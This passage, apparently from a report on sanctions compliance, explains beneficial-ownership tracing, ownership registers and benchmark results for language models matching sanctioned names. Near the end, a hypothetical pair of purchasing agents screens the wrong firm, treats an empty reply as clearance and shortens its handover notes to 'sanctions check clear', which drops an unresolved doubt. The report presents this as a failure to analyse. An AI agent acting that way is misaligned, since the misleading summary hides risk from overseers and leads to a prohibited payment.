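A nominee holds shares, or sits on a board, on behalf of another person. The share register correctly lists the nominee as the shareholder, so a search of it will be accurate but will miss the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Lawyers and trust companies provide nominees for many lawful reasons, including privacy. A relative or employee of a listed person can serve the same purpose less formally.

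Layers of companies make the search for owners longer and can make parts of it impossible. If Tarn Holdings were in a country whose register shows directors but not shareholders, the search for Corvane's owners would stop at Tarn. Some firms that reported suspected breaches to the FCA had struggled to trace owners higher up the chain or to connect a counterparty to a listed person. Some of the links emerged only through new outside intelligence. The FCA also found that firms did not always know who the end investors were when investments passed through several distributors.

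A listed party can also keep its name out of a transaction by having a company it doesn't own pay or receive the money. In October 2026 the US Treasury described how A7, a Kremlin-backed financial technology company, used hundreds of "sub-agents" to make payments. MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that no Russian or other sanctioned customer appeared in the payment chain. A sub-agent's complete ownership chart might show nothing wrong, because its link to the sanctioned customer was the work it did for A7.

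*Global Shell Games* (2012), a field experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested how easily someone could set up a company without proving who they were. The three posed as consultants who wanted to form a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that sell companies, in 182 countries. They varied details such as the customer's apparent nationality and line of work.

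Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the international standard made no clear difference. Firms were less likely to ask for certified documents when they were offered extra money for confidentiality.

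These percentages leave out the firms that never answered, some of which may have been suspicious of the request. The researchers also stopped before buying a company, so a firm that asked for nothing by email might have asked for a passport later. The results are more than a decade old and many countries have tightened their rules since, so they can't be used to estimate how many companies formed today are anonymous. But a company that someone formed in 2012 without showing a passport may still be trading.

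### What ownership registers contain

The United States has no public register where a payer can look up who owns a supplier. A 2021 law, the Corporate Transparency Act, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Under that rule, only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. The law also limits access to the database mainly to public authorities and to banks checking their customers, so ordinary businesses can't search it.

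EU countries have registers of beneficial owners, but many are no longer open to everyone. In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that giving the public access violated the owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and several governments closed their registers soon afterwards. A 2024 directive limits public access to people with a "legitimate interest", and gives member states until 10 July 2026 to put these provisions into national law.

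The directive recognises journalists and campaign groups who work on financial crime. It also recognises anyone who is likely to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering, so a manufacturer checking a new supplier could qualify. The registers have 12 working days to answer a first application, which is soon enough for a firm taking on a supplier but too late for an agent about to pay an invoice due the same afternoon.

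Britain has the most open of the three systems. Anyone can search Companies House, the official company register, for free to find the people with significant control of a company. These are mainly people with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or the right to appoint most of the board. Draft guidance from the UK government also covers people who have significant influence over a trust or firm that meets one of the conditions.

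The thresholds do not match OFAC's rule. If P owns 30% of a British company and Q owns 20%, the register of people with significant control will normally show P and leave out Q. A payer who relied on it would find only one listed owner, P, and wrongly conclude that the company was not blocked. The register also gives stakes in bands, one of which runs from just over 25% to exactly 50%. A listed person with 26% therefore looks the same as one with 50%, but the rule blocks the company only in the second case. The payer would need the company's full list of shareholders to tell the difference.

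Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies and new people with significant control have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had a 12-month transition. The check makes it harder to register an invented person or use a stranger's name, but a nominee can pass it with a genuine passport because it does not establish that the verified person owns the shares for their own benefit.

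Registers also lag behind changes in ownership. British companies normally have 14 days to report a new controlling owner, and some report late. A listed person may sell or give away shares just before or after being listed, which is when a payer most needs to know the exact date of the transfer.

### Why matching names does not find a parent company

Name-matching software is of little use for finding a company's owner, because a subsidiary often has a completely different name from its parent. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured this problem using 6.6 million records of US federal contract awards. Suppliers to the US government must declare their ultimate parent company, so the records contain known links for testing the software.

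The resulting benchmark, CORPFAM, has 13,716 true links between a supplier and its parent, and three false pairs for each true one. In 55% of the true links, supplier and parent have the same name after minor cleaning. In another 21.5% they share a distinctive word, and in the remaining 23.5% they share none, as with Blue Aerospace and its owner, HEICO.

Gupta first tested several methods of candidate search. The table gives the share of links between unlike names that each method found.

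| Method of candidate search | Links between unlike names found |
|---|---|
| Names that sound alike (Soundex) | 0.25% |
| Names close together in alphabetical order | 2.05% |
| Same postal code, or same city and state | 2.39% |
| Shared runs of four letters | 2.79% |
| Similar embeddings from a small language model | 2.89% |
| All methods together, including shared words | 6.8% |

Even with every method combined, 93.2% of these links never reached the matching step. The combined search also produced 13.1 million candidate pairs, about 8.5 times as many as a search for shared words alone. Gupta concludes that candidate search, not matching, is the bottleneck.

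That is correct, but the matchers also failed on pairs they did see. The best of the five found 4.7% of the links between unlike names, so the matchers would have rejected nearly all the true pairs even if the candidate search had found every one. Both steps fail because nothing in the names "Blue Aerospace" and "HEICO" shows that one company owns the other. Gupta reaches the same conclusion and recommends using ownership filings to propose candidates. The filings would also provide evidence for the links.

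Addresses and phone numbers did not make up for the missing evidence. Only 5.9% of the parents appeared in the data as recipients of a federal award, so the data had no address or phone number for the rest. Where it had an address for both companies, no more than 10% of true pairs in any group shared one.

To test whether the links between unlike names were errors in the data, Gupta checked 794 of them against the lists of subsidiaries that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and confirmed 64.2%. The same test using the filing of a randomly chosen wrong parent produced matches for only 0.16%. The true share of correct links is probably above 64.2%, since companies may leave minor subsidiaries out of these lists.

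The benchmark probably makes the task look easier than it is in sanctions work, because its suppliers had declared their parent companies to the government, whereas a sanctioned owner may be trying to hide. It links companies to their parents but not to the people who ultimately own them, and it does not give the ownership percentages needed to apply OFAC's rule. It also covers only one year of US contracting. Gupta did not test whether large language models already know facts such as who owns Blue Aerospace.

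A similar name is also poor evidence that two companies belong together. The two strongest matchers wrongly linked 4.6% and 6.5% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. An agent that treated every company called "Tarn" as part of Tarn Holdings would stop payments to innocent firms and still miss Corvane.

Even declared ownership can be wrong. Gupta compared two official sources of the same registration data for 248 suppliers and found that they named substantively different parents for 18.5% of them. For another 264 suppliers, one source gave a parent and the other gave none. The causes included recent changes of ownership, registrations that had not been updated after a takeover, and mistakes. One supplier, a moving company, was listed as the parent of 103 waste-management firms. An agent that queried only one of these sources would have had no sign that the other gave a different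 answer.

Some firms add a company to their own screening lists when they know or suspect that a listed party owns it, which the FCA counts as good practice. Checking a payee then takes only an ordinary name match, because someone has already researched the ownership. This method works only for companies that the research identified, and the list needs updating whenever ownership changes.

### Barclays in Zimbabwe

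In February 2016 Barclays agreed to pay OFAC $2,485,890 over payments for companies that were not on any American sanctions list. OFAC had listed the Industrial Development Corporation of Zimbabwe, a state-owned company, in July 2008. Several corporate customers of Barclays' subsidiary in Zimbabwe were at least half-owned by that corporation, directly or indirectly. Between July 2008 and September 2013, Barclays processed 159 payments for them, totaling about $3.4 million, through banks in the United States.

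OFAC attributed much of the failure to the subsidiary's customer records, which did not reliably identify owners in a form the bank could screen. Even a perfect search for the customers' own names would have found nothing. The failure was also hard for the bank to notice, because a customer with no recorded owner produced the same clean result as one whose owners somebody had checked.

### When the owner is unknown

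"No listed owner found" can mean that somebody identified and screened all the significant owners and found no match, or that the search ended at a holding company in a closed register and the owners behind it were never screened. Many systems would return the same reply in both cases, and an agent that treats it as permission to pay will make the same mistake as Barclays.

For OFAC's rule, simple arithmetic separates the two. K is the total of the stakes that blocked owners are known to hold, and U is the total of the stakes whose owners are unidentified or may themselves be blocked.

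- If K is 50% or more, the company is blocked.
- If K plus U is less than 50%, the rule does not block the company, whoever the unidentified owners turn out to be.
- If K is below 50% but K plus U is 50% or more, the answer is unknown.

Suppose a listed person owns 20% of a supplier, identified people who aren't listed own 65%, and nobody knows who owns the remaining 15%. Listed people can own at most 35%, so the rule doesn't block the supplier. If the listed person owned 40% and the unknown share were still 15%, listed people could own up to 55%, so the rule might block the supplier. A system that reports only the known listed share is misleading because it shows 0% both for a supplier whose owners are all unknown and for one whose owners are all known and unlisted.

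These limits hold only if the recorded owners are the real ones, and they apply only to the test based on shares. For a British payer, the threshold changes to more than 50% for any one listed person, and no calculation can rule out control through a side agreement or a relative. Ruling out such control requires evidence about who appoints the directors and who gives the instructions.

If a completed search finds no listed owner, the payer is usually justified in going ahead with the payment, unless something else suggests a nominee or a sham sale. The record should show the owners identified and the source and date of the information. If a listed person holds a minority stake, the payer also has reason to check who signed the contract and who will receive the money.

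Not knowing who owns a supplier justifies holding its payment while someone finds out more. The supplier can often settle the question by providing a shareholder list and an extract from its home register, if someone checks them against another source. The FCA criticised firms whose sanctions questionnaires only recorded customers' assurances about themselves. It also describes an insurer that had contractual assurances about a shipment but found inconsistencies and checked the ship's movements independently. When further questions did not resolve its concerns, the insurer escalated and reported the case.

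Holding every payment to a supplier with an unknown owner would be impractical for most businesses, since few have full ownership charts for small local suppliers. HM Treasury expects firms to adjust their checks to the risk and does not prescribe a fixed level. A $200 repair bill from a long-established local firm needs much less research than a $40,000 order from a new trading company whose owner is a holding company in a country with a closed register. Firms told OFSI that in harder cases they carry out extra checks, pay for legal advice, or delay the decision and refer it to senior staff. An agent can do some of the extra checks itself, but if they leave K plus U at 50% or more, it should escalate the case and clearly mark the gap in the ownership chart.

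## How well language models match names and records

A language model can use information that a spelling comparison lacks, such as that "Int'l" stands for "International" or that Abdurrahman is a Turkish form of Abd al-Rahman. In published tests, most language models wrongly match far fewer innocent parties than older matching programs do. But some models miss more listed parties than the simple programs they might replace, and small models can do very badly when names are not in Latin letters.

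### Results on sanctions records

The largest public test uses OpenSanctions Pairs, a set of 755,540 pairs of records. OpenSanctions' analysts labelled the pairs between 2021 and 2025 while merging entries for the organisation's own database. About 77% of the pairs describe the same party. Smith and colleagues gave samples of these pairs to nine language models, which read both records in each pair and answered "positive" (same party) or "negative".

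Smith and colleagues report two basic rates. Recall is the share of true matches that a method finds, so one minus recall is the miss rate. Precision is the share of its declared matches that are true. Their main measure, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenSanctions' older matching program had a precision of 84.46%, a recall of 99.42% and an F1 of 91.33%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest F1, at 98.95%. The table scales the results to 10,000 pairs, of which 7,690 are true matches.

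| Method | F1 | Misses | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.95% | 68 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.53% | 101 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.76% | 52 | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.45% | 611 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92.68% | 43 | 1,170 |
| OpenSanctions' older program | 91.33% | 45 | 1,410 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a higher F1 score than the older program but misses almost 14 times as many true matches. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and weaker model from the same company, misses the fewest. The F1 ranking doesn't show these differences because a miss lowers the score by about as much as a false match does, even though a miss is far worse under sanctions law.

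A firm can choose better by deciding how many false matches it would accept to avoid one miss. On these pairs, replacing the older program with Claude Opus 4.5 adds about 566 misses and removes about 1,340 false matches. So the older program is better for a firm that considers a miss more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false match.

That figure depends on how many of the pairs are true matches. If only one pair in 1,000 were a true match, the same change would remove nearly 8,000 false matches for every extra miss, and a firm might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.5. On this evidence, though, GPT-4o is usually the better choice, since it misses far fewer matches and makes only slightly more false ones.

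Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Smith and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro on only 800 pairs, and it missed about eight of roughly 615 true matches. Its underlying miss rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.5%, which includes GPT-4o's 0.9%. Analysts also labelled the pairs from incomplete evidence, so a few of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Most of the records are public, so the models may have seen some in training.

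### The effect of the prompt, the threshold and the merged pairs

The standard prompt instructed each model to look for conflicts between two records and to treat them as the same party unless it found one, and stated that a missing field is not evidence of a difference. These instructions suit sanctions work because a sparse list entry leads to a match by default. But they also encourage a model to treat any small discrepancy as proof that two people are different. Smith and colleagues found that many of the models' missed matches came from dates or identity numbers that differed by a single digit.

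They also used an automatic tool that rewrote the prompt and tested the new versions on 200 sample pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the new prompt raised F1 from 94.05% to 95.94%. But recall fell from 98.67% to 93.97%, so the model missed more than four times as many true matches. The best rewritten prompt for the DeepSeek model also raised F1 but roughly tripled the miss rate. A developer who tuned a screening agent to maximise F1 could make it more likely to pay a listed party.

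The older program ran at the very low threshold of 0.15, and a higher one would have produced fewer false matches but more misses. The comparison shows the program at only that one setting, while the language models answered only yes or no and had no threshold to adjust.

Analysts did not review about a third of the pairs in the dataset. When analysts merge two records of a politician, for example, the software automatically merges the records of that politician's time in office. All of the unreviewed pairs are true matches, and they make up 44% of the dataset's true matches.

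Smith and colleagues argue that the merged pairs raise every method's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. This holds only if every method makes errors on the merged pairs at the same rate, and the paper doesn't score those pairs separately. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8% of the true matches overall. Among the pairs that analysts judged, which contain the people and companies a sanctions check is meant to find, it missed between 0% of the true matches, if all its misses were merged pairs, and 14%, if none were.

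### The Federal Reserve staff study

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve Board staff members Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with fuzzy matching, which looks for approximate matches in spelling. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four others: an identical copy, a variant that should match, a similar one that should not, and an unrelated one. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the matching variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the similar non-match was "Mellot Insurance Corp."

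Four larger models and four smaller ones, from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, scored each pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield averaged the results over match thresholds from 80 to 95. Compared with the best fuzzy method, the larger models found 11% more true matches and produced 92% fewer false positives. The smaller models also found 11% more true matches and produced 80% fewer false positives.

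The 11% is a relative increase. No method can find more than 100% of the matches, so the best fuzzy method found at most about 90%. The gain depends heavily on the fuzzy method used for comparison. Against an average of four basic methods on unprocessed text, the language models found 40% more matches. After Allen and Hatfield expanded common abbreviations, such as "ltd" to "limited", the gain fell to about 17%. It fell to 11% when they also used a method that chooses between several spelling measures. Much of what the models added was knowledge of abbreviations, which a firm can put into a short table at almost no cost.

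The models produced fewer false positives than every fuzzy method, but the drop depends partly on what the test counts as a non-match. A model that rejected "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a match for "Mellat Insurance Company" got credit for avoiding a false positive. In real screening, a one-letter change in a transliterated name may be another spelling of the same name, as it was in the Bank of Scotland case. Korvan and Corvane, the pair of names in the purchasing example, closely resemble one of the study's non-matches.

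OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the variants, and Allen and Hatfield reviewed them. They left GPT-4o out of the main comparison to keep the test independent of the models in it. Even so, variants written by one language model may be easier for other language models to recognise than a clerk's typing error or a deliberate disguise.

The names and addresses came from ten countries that mainly use the Latin alphabet: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Allen and Hatfield note that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. They left out people's names because the lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. The study is therefore good evidence about company names that differ in wording and abbreviation, but it does not cover the names that are hardest to screen.

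### A cascade of cheap and expensive matchers

Language models are much slower than fuzzy matching methods. In the Federal Reserve study, the larger language models took an average of 180 seconds to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds. At the language models' speed, comparing one payee with 10,000 list entries one after another would take about 75 minutes.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy pairs and a language model sees only the rest:

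1. If the two names or addresses are identical, the cascade gives the pair a score of 100.
2. Otherwise it calculates a fuzzy score. Below 45 it treats the pair as a clear non-match and returns 0.
3. Above 98 it treats the pair as a clear match and returns 100.
4. It sends any pair with a score between those limits to a language model, whose score becomes the result.

The cascade cut the average time for the larger models by 45%, to 99 seconds, with almost the same accuracy. Using only the fastest large model halved the time again. The saving could be greater in live screening, where most list entries look nothing like a given payee. Half the pairs in the study were difficult by design.

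Allen and Hatfield chose the limits of 45 and 98 based on results from their own test, so the limits may not work as well on other data. The lower limit is the more dangerous because, like candidate search, it can reject a true match before a language model compares the names. A name in Cyrillic letters shares almost no characters with its Latin spelling, so the pair's fuzzy score would be close to zero, and the cascade would reject the pair unless the software first converted both names to one alphabet.

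### A test of clearing alerts in Turkey

A bank's reviewer has to match records and also apply the bank's policy on when the evidence is strong enough to clear an alert. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested this task with three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. Huyut pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data.

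Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers and screened them against 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. 1,200 of the customers were listed people under various forms of their names. Half of these had a date of birth that matched the list, and half had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not on the lists. Some had a listed person's name but a date of birth at least five years from that person's, and some had a listed person's date of birth but only a similar surname.

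The first step was an ordinary fuzzy search, which raised an alert for any name that scored at least 85 out of 100. A second version added embeddings. The table shows the share of listed customers that each version found.

| Form of the name | Fuzzy search | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order or a missing part | 100% | 100% |
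| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The search handled typing errors almost perfectly but missed nearly a third of the Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. These are ordinary spellings that could appear on a customer's Turkish identity document. A bank that tested its system only with typing errors would not have found this problem. Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, perhaps because the list entries for those names often include the original script.

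The models then reviewed the alerts under a 291-word policy. It allowed them to clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with every date on the list entry, or if the names were truly different. It required them to ignore minor date discrepancies and to treat variations in spelling and word order as the same name. Huyut compared the models with a simple program that cleared alerts by applying the policy's date rule exactly and escalated the rest.

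With the fuzzy search alone, the models wrongly cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed customers who had raised an alert. Of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, the date rule sent 298 for further review, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent 206, Qwen3.8 Flash Next 86 and Gemma 4 31B seven. Most of the reduction came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different surname, because the date rule could not clear them.

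The search missed many more listed people than the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, while each model wrongly cleared between 17 and 25. Gemma, which missed the fewest, escalated 1,100 of the 1,200, and a perfect reviewer would have escalated 1,117.

### The error that reversed the safety result

Huyut's main safety test checked whether each model's miss rate could plausibly exceed the date rule's by more than two percentage points. All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the date rule had missed some listed customers, which should have been impossible because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date.

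The cause was a fault in the program that created the customers. To make a minor discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the new day was zero or above 28, it used 18 instead. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy counts as a real conflict. The fault affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert.

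The policy required clearing all 20 faulty records, but the test counted each clearance as a miss and each escalation as a success. The date rule cleared all 20, while the models escalated all or nearly all of them. The table shows the number of misses with and without these records.

| Reviewer | Misses among all 1,117 | Misses among the 1,097 without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 20 | 0 |
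| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 25 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 17 |

Without the faulty records, none of the models passed. Their miss rates could plausibly be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points above the rule's. Huyut reports both analyses and concludes that a model should not decide whether dates conflict. A rule could compare the dates and a model only the names, but Huyut did not test this combination.

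The corrected result still favors the date rule. No listed customer in the repaired data has a conflicting date, so a rule that clears people only for conflicting dates cannot miss anyone. Real records contain wrong dates. If a clerk had typed the 18th for a listed person born on the 30th, the date rule would have cleared that person, while the models would probably have escalated the case. The study shows that the models apply this policy less reliably than a simple program does, but not which would miss fewer listed people in a bank's real files. Huyut did not test human reviewers, so the results do not show how the models compare with the staff they might replace.

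### How each model failed

The three models had similar miss rates for different reasons. Of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 21 misses, 20 involved customers with a minor date discrepancy, which the model usually labeled a conflict, contrary to the policy in its prompt. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in other models, but their prompt had told the models to look for conflicts. Huyut's prompt listed the harmless discrepancies, so explaining them may not be enough to prevent the error.

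In 11 of its 17 misses, Gemma 4 31B decided that the customer had a different name from the listed person, typically when the words were in another order or contained a typing error. This tendency probably helps explain why it escalated innocent customers only seven times. A bank that looked only at workload would have chosen Gemma for that low number, without knowing what kinds of listed people it was letting through.

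In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen3.8 Flash Next cleared the customer even though its answer described the name as a variant of the listed one and the date as compatible, a combination that the policy required it to escalate. A supervisor who read only the explanation would have seen a correct analysis and might not have noticed the wrong decision below it.

All three models assessed the date of birth correctly in more than 98% of alerts, but a few lines of ordinary code can compare dates without error. Huyut ran the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and larger models or ones that reason before answering might do better. The customers were also invented, and everyone on the list had a recorded date of birth, which many real entries lack.

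### Names in non-Latin scripts

Smith and colleagues report that language models often miss true matches when the two records use different scripts. Only 3.8% of their pairs combine a Latin-script name with a non-Latin one, so a model could do badly on these pairs and still get a high overall score.

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) studied how script affects name matching. They collected 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person, such as a usual name and a birth name or pseudonym. Each name had an established spelling in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked five models whether the two names in each pair referred to the same person, changing only the script.

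Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, identified 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari when the questions were in Marathi. It rejected nearly all the false pairs in both scripts. In a second test, it identified 5.3% of the true pairs in Malayalam, a script from southern India, and 48.8% when the same names were in Latin letters.

The model had more useful information than its answers showed. Gopal and colleagues looked at the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" before answering. In Malayalam, a randomly chosen true pair had a 92.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one, but nearly all the scores fell below the point at which the model would say yes.

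Much of the problem was therefore a badly placed threshold. Gopal and colleagues used a separate set of Devanagari names to choose a fixed amount to add to every score. On 120 new pairs, the model then recognised 80.8% of true matches, up from 5.8%, and accepted 5% of false pairs, up from 0.8%. A developer needs the model's scores and some labelled examples to make this correction, so an agent that receives only a yes or no answer cannot make it.

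Other models had different biases. Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of the true pairs in Devanagari but also about three-quarters of the false ones. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model adapted for Indian languages, accepted 75.2% of the true pairs in Devanagari, compared with 14.3% for a Mistral model of the same size. It also accepted many more false pairs when the question was in Marathi, so part of the difference may be a greater tendency to accept any pair.

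Using each person's established Latin spelling helped Qwen, but automatically converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters did not reliably help. The five conversion methods produced the established spelling for fewer than 5% of the names. A screening system that converts foreign names before giving them to a model may therefore gain much less from this step than its developers expect.

The study shows that a model's accuracy in English can be a very poor guide to its accuracy on the same people in another script. Its results don't give a miss rate for sanctions screening, because the models were small and fairly old and were given only names, with no dates of birth or nationalities. Linking a birth name to a pseudonym is also harder than recognising two spellings of one name.

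### Newer models and evidence beyond the name

No published test of sanctions matching seems to cover the strongest public models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, the small open model Qwen3-8B and three versions of GPT-5.6. The test used people from the history of the Mongol Empire, whose names appear in many languages and scripts. The models could answer that two names referred to the same person, that they referred to different people, or that the evidence was insufficient.

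Given only the names in 316 pairs, the four commercial models declined to decide in 64% to 96% of cases. When they did decide, they were right at least 96% of the time. Qwen3-8B always gave a definite answer and was right in 67% of cases.

Chen and Zhang then added short descriptions from historical sources to 108 of the pairs. The commercial models answered at least 99% of these correctly. In five pairs, two different people had identical names. Given only the names, the five models gave no correct answers in 25 attempts, counting a refusal to decide as incorrect. Given the descriptions as well, they gave 24 correct answers and declined once.

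Seeing the names sometimes misled Qwen3-8B. It answered 94% of the 108 pairs correctly from the descriptions alone, but 88% when it also saw the names. That difference could be due to chance, but all 13 errors it made with the names shown were cases where it judged two different people to be the same. It had correctly separated ten of those pairs when it saw only the descriptions. In four of the 13, it noted conflicting facts in its explanation but still answered that the people were the same. The newer Qwen model in Huyut's study behaved similarly, though there the contradiction led the model to clear listed people.

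OpenSanctions has seen similar benefits from descriptive text. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system in which one language model judges whether two records match and another looks for reasons to doubt that judgment. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two records of a Chinese politician had the same name, birth month and ethnicity. The second model flagged the proposed match because one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the national legislature and the other in the Gansu delegation.

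The models also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. OpenSanctions reports that some had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister, because the two jobs are different. It gives no error rates, so its examples don't show how often models make such mistakes. Adding a second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

The historical test probably makes matching look easier than it is in sanctions work. Chen and Zhang included descriptions only where they could trace reliable evidence for both people. A purchasing agent may have only an invoice with a company name and a bank account number. That is closer to the names-only test, in which the best models usually declined to answer.

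### Why the results do not form one ranking

Each study asked the models a different question about a different mixture of cases.

| Study | What the model compared | True matches in the test | What it had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Full records that candidate search had already paired | 77% of pairs | Same party or not |
| Allen and Hatfield | Two company names or two addresses | 50% of pairs | A score from 0 to 100 |
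| Huyut | A customer's details and a list entry, after an alert | 40% of customers with alerts | Clear or escalate under a policy |
| Gopal and colleagues | Two names | 50% of pairs | Same person or not |
| Chen and Zhang | Two historical names, with or without descriptions | 50% of names-only pairs | Same, different or insufficient evidence |

The share of true matches in a test can by itself change F1 substantially. A program that answered "same" to every pair would have an F1 of 87% in Smith and colleagues' test and 67% in a test where half the pairs matched. In a single dataset of companies and their parents, Gupta found that answering "same" every time gave an F1 of 98.6% for pairs with identical names and 18.5% for pairs that shared only a distinctive word. Gupta therefore compared the groups by recall, which does not change with the number of non-matching pairs in the test.

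If GPT-4o kept the error rates it had on the OpenSanctions pairs, but only 100 of 100,000 pairs were true matches, it would still find 99 of them but would also wrongly match about 4,000 innocent parties. Its F1 would fall from 99% to below 5% because true matches were rarer, even though the model would be no worse at comparing two records.

Recall avoids that problem, but it depends on which true matches are counted. In Huyut's study, Gemma's recall was 98.5% among listed customers who had raised an alert and 91.7% among all listed customers. GPT-4o's recall of 99.1% in Smith and colleagues' test also excludes anyone the candidate search missed. Recall also depends on how hard the true matches are to recognise. "Mellat Ins. Co.", for example, is much easier to recognise than a pseudonym in Malayalam.

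The studies also differ in whether they count a declined decision as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the commercial models in Chen and Zhang's test, scored 4% when given only names, because it declined to decide on 96% of the pairs. All the decisions it made were correct. If a bank had sent every declined pair to its staff, the model's answers would have let no true match through, but the staff would have had to review nearly every pair.

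## How an agent turns an uncertain identity into a prohibited transaction

In the tests described so far, a model compared two records that someone had already chosen. A purchasing agent has to find the records itself, decide whether to screen them, and act on the answer. An agent that compares names well can still pay a listed party if it makes a mistake before or after the comparison.

### From a purchase request to a payment

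The purchase from Corvane Marine Supply can go wrong at several steps. Suppose the manufacturer uses two agents, one to find and check suppliers and another to pay invoices.

1. An engineer writes, "Order the pump parts from Corvane Marine and pay the invoice when it comes." The engineer has been emailing a particular firm, but the message gives only a name.
2. The purchasing agent searches a company database, which finds three similar firms. It shows the best match, Corvane Marine Supply Ltd, and a count of three.
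3. The agent takes the first result without opening the other two. One of them is Korvan Marine Supplies, the listed firm that has been writing to the engineer under the name Corvane.
4. The agent sends the first firm's full name to a screening tool set to exact matching. The tool returns an empty list, which means only that no entry has precisely that name. The agent records the supplier as cleared.
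5. The invoice arrives. It gives a different country from the database, and the bank account belongs to "Korvan Marine". The agent notes that this is probably a trading name and that someone should confirm it.
6. The agent shortens its notes for the handover to "Supplier verified, sanctions check clear, invoice matches order." The question about the account has gone.
7. The payment agent checks the amount, the order number and its spending limit. It enters Corvane Marine Supply Ltd as the payee, copies the account number from the invoice and sends $40,000 to Korvan.

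Suppose that at step 3 there was a 70% chance that the first result was the right firm. The clean screening result applied only to the firm in that first result, so it did not reduce the 30% chance that this was the wrong firm. By step 6 that doubt no longer appears in the record, although nobody has resolved it, so the payment agent treats the firm's identity as settled.

### Four ways the check can fail

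| Failure | How it could happen here | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | Each agent assumes that the other one screens suppliers | No query before the payment |
| Wrong party screened | The agent screens Corvane and pays Korvan | A clean result for a company that never received the money |
| Result misread | The agent treats an empty reply to an exact-match search as clearance | A correct reply followed by a wrong conclusion |
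| Doubt noticed but not acted on | The agent questions the account name, and the payment goes ahead | A written warning followed by a payment |

These failures need different remedies. A rule that blocks any payment without a screening record would prevent the first failure, but it would not have stopped the payment in the example, where the other three all occurred. Avoiding any one of those three might have been enough to stop it.

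Ignoring a doubt is the hardest failure to defend, because OFAC considers whether the payer overlooked warning signs. To tell the failures apart, an investigator would need to know which name, registration number and bank account the agent checked, and with what settings, so a log entry that reads only "sanctions check clear" isn't enough.

### Whether agents ask or guess

Two studies from 2026 test mistaken identity directly, though neither involves sanctions. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." Sometimes there was one reservation under that name and sometimes two. The agents could search, open records and cancel a booking permanently. Each agent attempted 16 such tasks, five times each, with several versions of the search tool. The table shows how often agents went ahead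 with the action.

| What the search tool returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The same, but the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
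| The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

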